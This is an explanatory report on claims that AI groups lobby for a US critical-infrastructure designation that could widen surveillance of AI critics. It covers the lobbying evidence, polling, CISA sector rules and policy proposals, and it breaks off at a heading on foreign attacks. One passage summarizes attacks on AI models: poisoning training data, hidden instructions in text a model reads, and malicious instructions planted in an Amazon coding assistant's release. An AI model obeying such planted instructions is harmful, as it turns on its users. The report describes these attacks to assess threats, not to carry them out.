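# The Report That AI Industry Groups Are Lobbying for Wider Surveillance of Their Critics

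## What did The American Prospect report?

On 20 November 2026 *The American Prospect*, a progressive US political magazine, reported that AI industry groups were pressing the federal government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a legal status that would widen the surveillance of people who criticize AI. The government gives this designation to sectors whose failure would gravely harm security, the economy or public health. The 16 current sectors cover dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals, among other things, but AI has no sector of its own. Supporters of a designation argue that health care, finance and manufacturing now depend so heavily on AI that one attack on it could disable all three at once. Companies in a designated sector exchange information about threats with government agencies, and the *Prospect* raised the concern that "threats" to an AI company might include people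 who protest against it.

The article is Daniel Boguslaw's *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026). Boguslaw is a freelance investigative reporter who covers national security and domestic surveillance, and also wrote *Minority Report*, about the FBI's search for AI tools to flag Americans before they act. The November article is part of a series. In May, Boguslaw wrote in *WIRED* about police and intelligence warnings of "anti-tech extremism". On 10 August, Boguslaw (2026) described in the *Prospect* how private intelligence firms sell reports on AI's critics. On 9 September, Boguslaw wrote about how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, monitors activists.

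A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A data center is a building full of computers that store, process and transmit data, and frontier labs need very large ones to train and run their models. Frontier labs and data centers attract different kinds of opposition, which is important for one of the article's statements.

### What the claims rest on

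Boguslaw opens with three claims: that AI industry groups have spent months pushing for the designation, that it would help AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange information on US citizens, and that it would serve "largely" to increase surveillance of individual critics. The second and third claims don't follow from the first, and each claim has a different kind of support.

The lobbying is the best-supported claim, because some of it took place in public and can be confirmed without anonymous sources. In August Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, published a 20-page report in favor of the designation. Its press statement, by Stephanie Justice, is titled *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*. But ARI's report is evidence of lobbying by only one group, and Boguslaw writes of "AI industry groups" in the plural.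 ARI also may not be what most readers would call an industry group. Boguslaw called it one of AI's "boosters" in September and an "AI advocacy organization" in November.

Lobbying by the companies themselves has grown. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported a spike in their lobbying spending in the third quarter of the year. The industry also faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation at the time, so the companies had other reasons to hire lobbyists. The rise in total spending doesn't show how much of the money, if any, went toward lobbying on the designation.

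The claim about the exchange of information is an inference about how the law and the agencies would work after a decision the government has not made. Boguslaw had already drawn the same inference in the September article, which argued that the designation would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google more access to intelligence from federal agencies and embolden the companies to shape what those agencies see as a threat.

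CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site with no stake in the argument about surveillance, backs up part of this. It reported in August that a designation gives an industry access, often for free, to help with incidents, security software, federal monitoring systems and "bespoke, real-time threat intelligence". Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked for "information sharing mechanisms" along with the designation. Both support the claim that more information would pass between the government and the companies.

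The words "on U.S. citizens" need more support than that. CyberScoop lists threat intelligence among tools for keeping computer networks running, and the danger ARI describes is an attack that takes AI systems offline or plants malicious code in them. A technical description of such code need not identify anyone except perhaps the attacker. A bulletin about a planned demonstration, however, is information about people, most of whom have done nothing unlawful. Both could be called threat intelligence, so the strength of Boguslaw's claim depends on how much more information about people a designation would let companies and agencies share than they already can.

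It also depends on who receives the information. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) protects the United States against terrorism and other domestic threats, and handles border security and disaster response. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates federal crimes and is the lead agency for domestic terrorism cases. Fusion centers are state or regional offices where local police and federal agencies pool intelligence. The phrase "exchange information with the government" could describe an AI company sending CISA a sample of hostile code or sending a fusion center the name of an activist, which are very different acts.

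Boguslaw attributes the claim that surveillance would be the designation's main use to unnamed sources, writing only that "sources tell the *Prospect*." National security reporters often cannot name their sources, and anonymity is no reason to think the sources are wrong. But readers can't tell whether these sources are lobbyists who heard the aim discussed, officials who would run the arrangement, or opponents of the industry who are guessing at its motives, and each would deserve very different weight.

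The wording also makes the claim hard to prove, because "largely" is true only if watching critics would outweigh the incident response, the software and the defense against hackers. "Would serve" could mean that the groups want the designation in order to watch their critics, and the evidence for that would be drafts, emails or testimony from people who took part. It could also mean that the designation would mostly have this effect, whatever anybody intended. The evidence for that would be how agencies and companies have treated opponents in industries that already have the status. The line beneath the article's headline is about intention, since it describes lobbyists who want the designation "so the industry can expand funding and surveillance". The sentence that cites the sources fits either meaning.

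Boguslaw does mention a more innocent explanation. Aviation and banking had recently suffered software outages, reportedly because companies rushed out patches for security flaws that AI had found. Boguslaw grants that these outages "may superficially lend credence" to the idea that data centers need the highest level of protection. "Superficially" seems right, because the failures were in bank and airline software and nobody had attacked a data center. But ARI's argument doesn't depend on the outages. ARI argues that an attack on AI systems could disable several sectors at once.

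### Are the critics a majority of the country?

Boguslaw writes that the designation would expose "individual critics of AI models" to surveillance and that, going by the midterm election results, these critics include "a majority of the country". If that is right, the article concerns the surveillance of most Americans rather than an activist fringe. The evidence of public hostility is strong, but the hostility is mostly toward data centers.

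The clearest results come from local ballots on 3 November 2026. CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 local measures in 10 states and described them all as restrictions on construction, which is not quite accurate. Lara Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (2026) shows that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have favored them. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

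The 27 included five complete bans, in California, Florida and Ohio, and twelve partial bans, some of which apply only to large data centers. Three places in Maine imposed six-month moratoriums. Others chose milder measures, such as zoning rules or a requirement that voters approve big projects. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding statements of opinion, and the industry lost all of those too. Local ballot measures on data centers have also multiplied quickly. Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed five earlier in the year. The year's total is now 50, including six votes before November, all of which went against data centers, and three due in December.

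These votes are a poor sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 41, according to Oliver Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Such measures usually reach the ballot because someone nearby has proposed a data center or organized against one, so people in the places that voted were already arguing about the issue. The electorates can also be tiny. Fewer than 12,000 people voted in an earlier election in Monterey Park, California, where a ban won by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business in *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

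The races for higher office involved far more voters but gave a less clear signal. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. In Ohio's Senate race, Trapnell noted, the winning Democrat, Sherrod Brown, called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". Andrew Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that voters' anger over data centers helped Democrats to win, while pro-industry super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend without limit) got little for their money. This is good evidence that the issue changed votes, but it cannot show how many, because people choose a governor for many reasons.

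Polls come closer to supporting Boguslaw's word "majority". The best support is CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reported from exit polls that "big majorities" of the year's voters opposed building data centers in their community. However, the sample included only people who voted, and the question was only about construction close to home. In Ohio, a Bowling Green State University poll in October, which Trapnell cited, found 71 percent in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers. Opinion was already lukewarm a year earlier. Fortune (2025) cited a September 2025 poll in which only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby.

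None of these questions was about AI models. Trapnell attributes opposition to data centers to their water and electricity demand, land use, noise and strain on local grids, and a person can have all of these objections and still use a chatbot regularly. A national poll in September by the AP-NORC Center, a polling organization, and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute did ask about AI more generally. It found that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's environmental impact, as PBS News reported in *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). This finding covers only one kind of harm, and a rise in concern doesn't by itself show that most Americans are concerned.

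Protests against the labs themselves are easier to interpret, because the protesters say what they oppose, but the crowds are small. On 19 November, the day before the article appeared, activists protested outside Nasdaq's headquarters in Times Square against Anthropic's record-setting stock market debut, and a photograph of them heads the article. Boguslaw had reported in August that hundreds of people gathered in San Francisco in July and went to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to protest against the existential risks of AI.

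Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in August that "the public has a negative view of AI" and called this a big problem, in a post that Boguslaw quoted in September. Boguslaw may well be right about the public mood, but the election results and exit polls support only the claim that most people who voted in 2026 did not want a data center in their community. Even if most people are critical of AI, that would not mean that most people face surveillance, because someone who only votes for a ban by secret ballot gives a security team nothing to record. People who organize, post under their own names or protest outside an office have more to fear.

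### Replies and follow-up

Neither ARI nor any frontier lab appears to have responded publicly to the article by early December 2026, and other news outlets seem not to have followed it up. Anthropic also did not reply to a request for comment on the *Prospect*'s earlier September article, and RANE Network, one of the intelligence firms in its August article, did not reply to several requests.

Boguslaw's earlier work received more coverage. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* took up the September article and quoted a legal expert on the pressure AI companies feel to tell the police too much. The news aggregator PulseAugur collected 24 items on the May *WIRED* investigation under *US authorities warn of 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, including a republication by *Ars Technica*. That investigation drew on more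 than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. The November article may have received less coverage partly because other journalists can do more with a cache of documents than with a sentence from unnamed sources. It had also been out for only two weeks, including Thanksgiving.

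## What is a critical infrastructure designation, and what would it change for AI companies?

The law defines "critical infrastructure," and presidents keep a separate list of the industries, or sectors, that the government treats as critical. The lobbying that Boguslaw reported is about the list. Being on it would give AI companies federal help and regular talks with security agencies, but they could get much of this without a sector of their own.

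### The definition and the 16 sectors

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. Under 42 U.S.C. 5195c, the term means systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that disabling or destroying them would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The definition applies to individual systems and assets rather than to whole industries, so a large data center might already meet it.

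This broad wording has caused trouble before. DHS's national database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Congress then ordered a shorter, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the country. That list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, and DHS put 88 of them in the top category. CISA and others told government auditors in 2022 that even the shorter list was of little use.

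Presidential directives set the list of sectors. The current directive, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), known as National Security Memorandum 22, replaced one from 2013. It kept the existing 16 sectors and assigned each to a sector risk management agency, the federal agency that works with the sector on its security. The Treasury is responsible for financial services, for example, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. CISA leads eight sectors, including information technology and communications, the two closest to AI.

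Memorandum 22 appears to still be in force, though its future is uncertain. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a shift of responsibility for infrastructure toward state and local governments and told the national security adviser to prepare new policy documents. A year later, the Congressional Research Service noted that those documents were still not available. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a June directive on the government's most sensitive computer systems, rescinded two older directives by name, but not Memorandum 22. *Securing the Stack* (2026), published the same month by the think tank American Security Project, still treated Memorandum 22 as the governing framework. A replacement could change the list of sectors, the duties of the lead agencies or both.

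### How the government adds a sector

The first step is to decide whether an industry qualifies. In the defense act for 2021, Congress told DHS to review the list and recommend additions, and CISA proposed a test for candidates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, the August report in favor of designating AI, sets out its four parts:

1. The candidate hangs together as a sector, because its assets, systems or networks perform shared functions for government, the economy or society.
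2. Disruption would have a debilitating effect on national security, economic security, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules, policies and governing bodies do not adequately manage risks across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that comes with a designation.

The second part largely repeats the statute. The third and fourth are harder for an industry that already falls partly under other sectors, as AI does. None of the four parts deals with harm to people outside the sector, so an official could apply the whole test to AI without considering surveillance of the industry's critics.

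CISA described the test as a framework to support decisions, and the test does not bind the president. The Federal Senior Leadership Council, a group of officials from agencies with infrastructure duties, helps evaluate the list under a charter that CISA (2024) published. DHS can then make a recommendation, but the president decides and does not need a vote in Congress.

The president must also choose a sector risk management agency, and a bid for designation can fail over that choice. Federal officials considered adding both space systems and the bioeconomy (the part of the economy that uses biotechnology, from engineered crops to drugs) before Biden issued Memorandum 22, but he added neither.

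Space has an obvious claim under the second part of the test, since phones, banks and aircraft rely on satellites for timing or navigation. But the Space Force runs GPS, the Transportation Department licenses launches, the Commerce Department licenses private imaging satellites, and the Federal Communications Commission licenses radio frequencies. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, said that when the government tried to make space a sector, every agency had to agree on which one would lead, which made it "very difficult to get those documents across the finish line." This is one former official's recollection, and other things may have made the process difficult.

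The bioeconomy probably faced a similar obstacle. The Agriculture Department, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency each regulate part of it, and much of it already belongs to the food and health care sectors. That makes it hard to show that the bioeconomy is a distinct sector or that nobody is managing its risks.

AI's supporters face the same difficulty. ARI wants CISA to lead, because AI is spreading through every other sector and CISA already coordinates across them. Hayden predicted a turf war, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles in AI policy under Trump. CISA's position has not obviously improved since then. Geller reported in November that the agency was missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The choice of lead agency could affect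 critics of AI. CISA is part of DHS, which works with fusion centers, while the Commerce Department has no comparable role in domestic intelligence.

A president could avoid this fight by keeping the list of 16 sectors and having DHS create an AI subsector. In January 2017, after Russian hackers had interfered in the presidential election, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson made election systems a subsector of the government facilities sector. Some state officials objected, but the change didn't require a new sector or presidential directive. An AI subsector within information technology would fall under CISA, which already leads that sector.

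### What a sector gains

A designation can give companies access to the free services and threat intelligence that CyberScoop described in August. CISA's free help covers physical security as well as computer networks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies in a designated sector can also advise the government and discuss sensitive risks with it through formal bodies.

The largest AI companies may benefit more from priority than from any of these services, because federal agencies have limited staff and money. Under Memorandum 22, CISA must identify "systemically important entities," organizations whose failure could set off a chain of nationally significant harm. Agencies use this list to help decide where to send risk information and other resources, and where to apply risk management requirements. The definition covers organizations that control critical infrastructure,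 whatever their sector, so a large cloud company could already qualify.

How much an AI company would receive in practice is hard to predict. The Congressional Research Service found that some government partnerships with industry had attracted little interest, while others had helped build active communities. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning." CISA has also been short of staff. Geller (2026) reported in September, in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, that the agency was still rebuilding.

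### What a sector takes on

The main new duty would be to report cyber incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Companies will have to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and about ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Such reports are now largely voluntary.

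The duty has not yet begun because CISA has not issued the final rule. The agency proposed a version in April 2024, missed Congress's deadline and then aimed for September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The review was still under way on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Companies can still press for changes during the review, and the law firm Wiley called its notice to clients *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

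The rule may cover frontier labs whether or not AI becomes a sector. Under the 2024 proposal, a company would identify the existing sector closest to its business and would have to report if it exceeded a size threshold or met that sector's criteria. A frontier lab would probably choose information technology, and the largest labs would probably exceed the size threshold. The final rule might set different criteria.

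CIRCIA also has little to do with protest. A demonstration outside an office is not a cyber incident, so the act would not require companies to report it. Mascellino noted that in November CISA expanded its existing incident form to include details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques. Such a report could still identify a person, most obviously a suspected hacker, but it would be poorly suited to giving the government a list of activists.

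Security standards are a possible second burden. According to WaterISAC, the threat-sharing center for water utilities, Memorandum 22 gave more weight to minimum requirements because voluntary measures had their limits. American Security Project goes further and says the lead agencies have authority to set such requirements. That seems too strong as a general statement, because a presidential memorandum cannot give an agency regulatory powers that Congress has withheld. The *Invisible Backbone* report asks Congress to empower the executive branch to set security baselines for AI, which suggests that ARI doesn't expect a designation to be enough.

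Some standards could apply to employees and contractors. No general federal rule requires background checks on everyone with access to an AI data center, and American Security Project considers this one of the gaps in the current system. Vetting these workers would mean collecting information about them, but that is very different from watching critics.

### ANCHOR-CI, and a way in for single companies

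For nearly 20 years, companies and government agencies met through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, abolished it in March 2025. Some companies became more guarded as a result, and the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank.

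DHS introduced the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on 1 July 2026. It allows four types of council. Sector councils continue the old arrangement, and regional councils cover risks to one part of the country. Cross-sector councils cover risks shared by several sectors, and industry councils are for businesses that don't fit neatly into any one sector. ANCHOR-CI lasts two years, and DHS can renew it for further two-year terms.

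The councils are relevant to Boguslaw's claim because they would give police and intelligence agencies a channel to AI companies. DHS wrote in its notice that the forums would bring "cybersecurity, law enforcement, intelligence, national security, and other government representatives" together with companies, as quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. Their work includes reviewing "the current threat environment," which could include physical threats as well as hacking. This doesn't show what the agencies and companies would discuss there.

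Outsiders would also find it hard to follow what ANCHOR-CI does, because DHS exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires federal advisory groups to announce their meetings, keep public records and have a balanced membership. The old council had the same exemption, although CyberScoop called it a key difference between the two. Journalists and campaigners can still use the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption does not put records beyond that law's reach, a former CISA official wrote in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*.

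Accounts differ on whether companies have regained their old legal protection. FDD's brief describes the protections as preserved, but Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks its predecessor's liability protections. FDD may have meant only the right to meet in private. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health care industry's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that legal exposure still often prevents companies from sharing information about sensitive incidents. Companies that fear lawsuits may say less in these meetings than either the government or Boguslaw expects.

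The biggest change is who chooses the members. Industries used to organize their own councils. Now the lead agencies can recommend members, but CISA's director makes the final decision and can also remove members. Hayden told CyberScoop that the director can add individual companies to existing sectors. If that is right, CISA could bring OpenAI or Anthropic into the information technology sector without a presidential decision or a dispute over which agency would lead.

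Hayden's description may overstate the power. Other accounts of the notice describe a power to appoint council members, and HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*, a reprint of the agency's announcement, describes ANCHOR-CI as an advisory framework. A council seat would let a company hear about threats and advise the government, but would not by itself subject the company to security standards or guarantee it free services. Still, the seat is the part that matters most for the surveillance claim. CISA could also seat AI companies on a cross-sector council about AI threats, one possibility the former CISA official suggested.

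### Do data centers and cloud services already have a sector?

The 16 critical infrastructure sectors partly cover AI data centers, but the data centers have no sector of their own. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, another former CISA official, lists cloud providers and data center operators among the businesses without a "natural home" in the 16 sectors, because they serve several at once. American Security Project also says AI data centers fall under various sectors with different lead agencies. A cloud service that sells computing looks like information technology, while the cables that link its buildings look like communications. A bank's own data center would come under financial services.

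Frontier labs fit more easily into existing sectors because they sell software and run it for customers. Hayden thought the government might eventually cover frontier models through the information technology or telecommunications sectors rather than a new one. A separate sector would therefore change less for Anthropic or OpenAI than one might expect. They would gain a lead agency responsible for AI as a whole, their own council, and a stronger claim to federal attention.

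What a designation would cover depends on how the government defines the sector. ARI's proposed sector includes labs, data centers, makers of specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The American Security Project proposes a narrower sector for AI data centers alone. Either version would include the data centers that local voters opposed in November, but only ARI's would clearly include the labs whose offices drew protesters in San Francisco.

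### The planned AI ISAC

An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis center, is a body through which companies in one industry exchange threat information with each other and with the government. ISACs share warnings day to day, while the councils discuss policy and risks. The Trump administration called for an AI ISAC led by DHS in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. CyberScoop reported that Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, discussed plans for it in February. By July 2026, he was the agency's acting director.

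CISA does not appear to have opened the center by early December 2026. In August, six months after Andersen's remarks, ARI still described information sharing as something the AI sector lacked. CISA has had other work in the meantime, including the reporting rule and the new councils.

The center doesn't depend on a designation. Space companies have had their own ISAC since 2019 even though space never became a sector, and the AI Action Plan did not make an AI ISAC conditional on AI becoming the seventeenth sector. If CISA completes its plan, AI companies will have a standing channel for threat information whether or not the president acts on ARI's request.

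## Who wants AI designated, and what reasons do they give?

The most detailed public arguments for designating AI come from two policy groups, ARI and the American Security Project, rather than AI companies. Both argue mainly that hostile governments could cripple the many services that now depend on a few AI systems, and only the American Security Project mentions protesters.

### ARI's argument

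Americans for Responsible Innovation published *The Invisible Backbone*, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, on 20 August 2026 as the first in a series on threats to AI infrastructure. Kelly and Maksimov define the AI sector as the organizations, facilities, technologies and industries whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. The sector includes labs, data centers, chipmakers and delivery platforms, as well as outside infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as the cables between AI data centers or a power plant on a data center campus. A local dispute over such a power plant would therefore also be a dispute about the AI sector.

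The argument for designation begins with how much other sectors already rely on AI. The Food and Drug Administration uses it to review drug applications, banks use it to detect fraud, and the military has used it to choose targets in Iran. Many AI tools run on foundation models, large general-purpose models that a few companies build and others adapt. Kelly and Maksimov argue that a flaw in one foundation model could spread to everything built on it, so an attack on one company could disrupt several sectors at once.

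They describe four main ways to attack the AI sector itself:

1. **Tampering with models.** An attacker can poison a model by slipping harmful examples into its training data, or can hide instructions in text that the model will later read. Developers may not notice, because a model's answers vary anyway and most of them will still look normal.
2. **Stealing models.** An attacker can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A rival can also "distill" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers.
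3. **Disrupting the supply of chips.** A government can restrict exports of critical minerals, as China has done with gallium and germanium, or a supplier can ship materials with tiny impurities that ruin chips.
4. **Spying on data centers.** Sounds and fluctuations in power use can reveal secrets such as encryption keys.

Attackers could also cut off a data center's electricity or communications. Large transformers often stand in lightly guarded substations and can take months or years to replace, and most AI data centers have only short-term backup power. Internet traffic from widely scattered data centers passes through a small number of exchange points, so damage to one could cut off several data centers from their users.

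In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept them from running. The incident supports the claim that one compromised AI product can expose many users. It is weaker evidence for making AI a new sector, because Amazon's software business already fits within the information technology sector.

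In April 2026, the White House's science office warned in a memorandum of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models and told federal agencies to work with companies on sharing information about them. ARI cites the memorandum as evidence of the threat, but it also shows that agencies can share information with AI labs without a designation.

The report and its bibliography never mention protesters, activists or domestic critics. The attackers it describes are mostly foreign governments, along with criminal hackers and dishonest employees. It comes closest to discussing domestic extremism in a passage about substations, where Kelly and Maksimov note that a single armed attacker can sometimes do serious damage and cite news coverage of an attack on California's grid. They also write that a threat requires both intent and capability to cause harm. Someone who pickets an office would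 not normally meet that definition, but ARI does not say what counts as harm, and its definition would not bind federal agencies.

The report doesn't mention monitoring protesters, so it doesn't directly support the claim that the designation would serve largely to watch critics. That claim still depends on Boguslaw's unnamed sources. But the omission doesn't prove that ARI has no such aim, because a group that wanted to monitor protesters would have good reason to leave that out of a public report.

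### What ARI wants the government to do

ARI asks the president to designate AI in a national security memorandum, which would make AI companies report cyber incidents under CIRCIA. The memorandum would also do seven other things:

1. Choose a sector risk management agency for AI.
2. Add AI to the national plan for managing infrastructure risks, which the government is supposed to update every two years.
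3. Empower the lead agency to develop security standards with other agencies and companies.
4. Bring AI companies together with the other sectors that depend on them.
5. Identify the most systemically important AI organizations, so that agencies can give them priority.
6. Direct intelligence agencies to assess risks to the AI sector and share their assessments with companies "as permitted by law and regulation."
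7. Allow the lead agency to coordinate financing and legal powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to secure supplies and speed up construction.

ARI also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force that would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers and develop enforceable standards. ARI recommends research grants through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would decide which systems belong in the sector, based partly on their capabilities and potential impact.

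The sixth item is the most relevant to surveillance. An intelligence estimate usually gives analysts' judgment about a threat and need not name any individual. However, ARI's wording is not limited to foreign threats, and the intelligence community includes parts of the FBI and DHS that work on domestic ones. An estimate could therefore discuss opponents of AI. The words "as permitted by law" keep existing legal limits but add no new ones, and ARI did not ask for a rule excluding lawful protest from these estimates.

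The seventh item might leave opponents of data centers less time to challenge a project, because ARI gives faster permitting as an example of how the lead agency could speed up construction. The American Security Project notes that federal law can't replace local zoning and land-use approvals, so the agency could not simply cancel November's local votes. Faster permitting would probably have the most effect on projects that need federal permits.

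### Is ARI an industry group?

ARI's proposals would impose costs on AI companies. In ARI's press statement, Justice wrote that the country should not rely solely on voluntary corporate measures to protect AI. ARI also opposed the ban on state AI laws that Republicans in Congress proposed in 2025 and that much of the technology industry supported.

Groups that openly represent the industry have different priorities. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign to promote federal regulation in place of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Much of Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) describes how the super PAC reported having $125 million and spent some of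 it opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored a state AI safety bill.

But ARI has a connection to Anthropic through its president, Brad Carson. Carson, a former Democratic congressman, also co-founded Public First, a political group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026) criticized Anthropic and other companies for deceptive election spending, so at least some progressives see this money as ordinary corporate influence. The donation did not go to ARI, and it doesn't show that Anthropic asked ARI to campaign for the designation.

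ARI's own funding is harder to assess. Neither the August report nor the press statement names its donors, and nonprofits usually don't have to name donors in the public versions of their tax returns. On this evidence, Boguslaw's description of ARI as an "AI advocacy organization" is fair. Calling it an industry group would require evidence that companies fund or direct it.

On the day Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called for the designation, it also published *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), an article by policy analyst Allie Maloney in favor of stricter limits on surveillance. Maloney discusses Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies may collect that message too and can later search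 for the American's communications without a warrant.

Maloney wants Congress to pass the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, which would require a warrant for such searches, with exceptions for emergencies. Section 702 expired on 12 June, but existing court approvals allow collection to continue until March 2027. Maloney argues that Congress should use this time to add protections, partly because AI makes it much easier to analyze large collections of private messages.

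The article makes it less likely that ARI wants the designation to spy on Americans, since a group with that aim would have little reason to campaign for warrants. But the article addresses only one kind of surveillance. A warrant rule for Section 702 would not stop an AI company's security team from sending the police a report about a protester, or a fusion center from sending one back. ARI could sincerely oppose warrantless searches and still support a designation that increased other kinds of monitoring.

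### Who else wants it?

The American Security Project published *Securing the Stack* two months before ARI's report. The paper calls for a new sector, led by CISA, that would cover only the largest and most strategically important AI data centers. It also calls for federal rules for their physical and cyber security, more money and staff for CISA, and a permanent extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share data on cyber threats with the government.

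Unlike ARI, the American Security Project treats some critics of AI as a physical danger. It says that "protesters and anti-AI groups" have launched homemade explosives at data center equipment such as generators, and that intelligence agencies have warned of further attacks. It considers Americans more likely than foreign agents to physically attack a data center in the United States. It also complains that operators rarely report physical intrusions to the government because no rule requires them to.

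This is the clearest public link between the campaign for designation and concern about protesters. The group's recommendations are about standards, cyber incident reports and coordination between agencies, and do not include monitoring protesters. But a rule requiring operators to report every physical intrusion could cover a protester who climbed a fence as well as a saboteur who damaged a generator, and the phrase "protesters and anti-AI groups" does not distinguish violent people from peaceful ones.

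Some other advocates have used similar language. ARI cites an April article by Oliver Jabbour for the World Economic Forum, whose title calls for people to start treating AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure. The American Security Project cites a May publication by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, *AI as Critical Infrastructure*. The foundation is the charitable arm of the country's largest business lobby, so its publication comes closer to industry support. However, the American Security Project cites it only about how AI helps manage emergencies, and using the phrase "critical infrastructure" in a title is not necessarily a request for the legal status.

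In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 29 April, Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warned at length about attacks on data centers but did not ask for an AI sector (Montgomery, 2026). Montgomery asked Congress to make space systems the 17th sector and to reject a proposed $707 million cut to CISA's funding. For data centers, Montgomery asked only that CISA explain where they and cloud services fit within the existing sectors. This suggests that someone can take the threat to data centers very seriously and still think Congress has higher priorities than a new AI sector.

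#### Have AI companies lobbied for it?

No known public record shows a frontier lab, data center operator or trade association asking the government to designate AI, so there is little public evidence for Boguslaw's phrase "AI industry groups." Companies could have asked in private meetings, and Boguslaw's sources may know of such requests.

Lobbying disclosures provide only limited evidence of who wants AI designated. More than a quarter of federal lobbyists did at least some work on AI in 2025, according to *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Lobbyists must choose a broad category for each activity, such as trade or defense, and describe the specific issues they worked on. Those descriptions can be as vague as "issues related to artificial intelligence," which could cover a designation without mentioning it. Reports for the last three months of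 2026 aren't due until January 2027.

AI companies might reasonably want the designation because it could bring federal help, priority treatment and faster construction. They might also oppose it because ARI wants it to lead to enforceable standards. A company that mainly wanted more threat intelligence could avoid some of these obligations by asking instead for the planned AI ISAC or a seat on an ANCHOR-CI council.

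### How serious are the threats?

#### Foreign attacks

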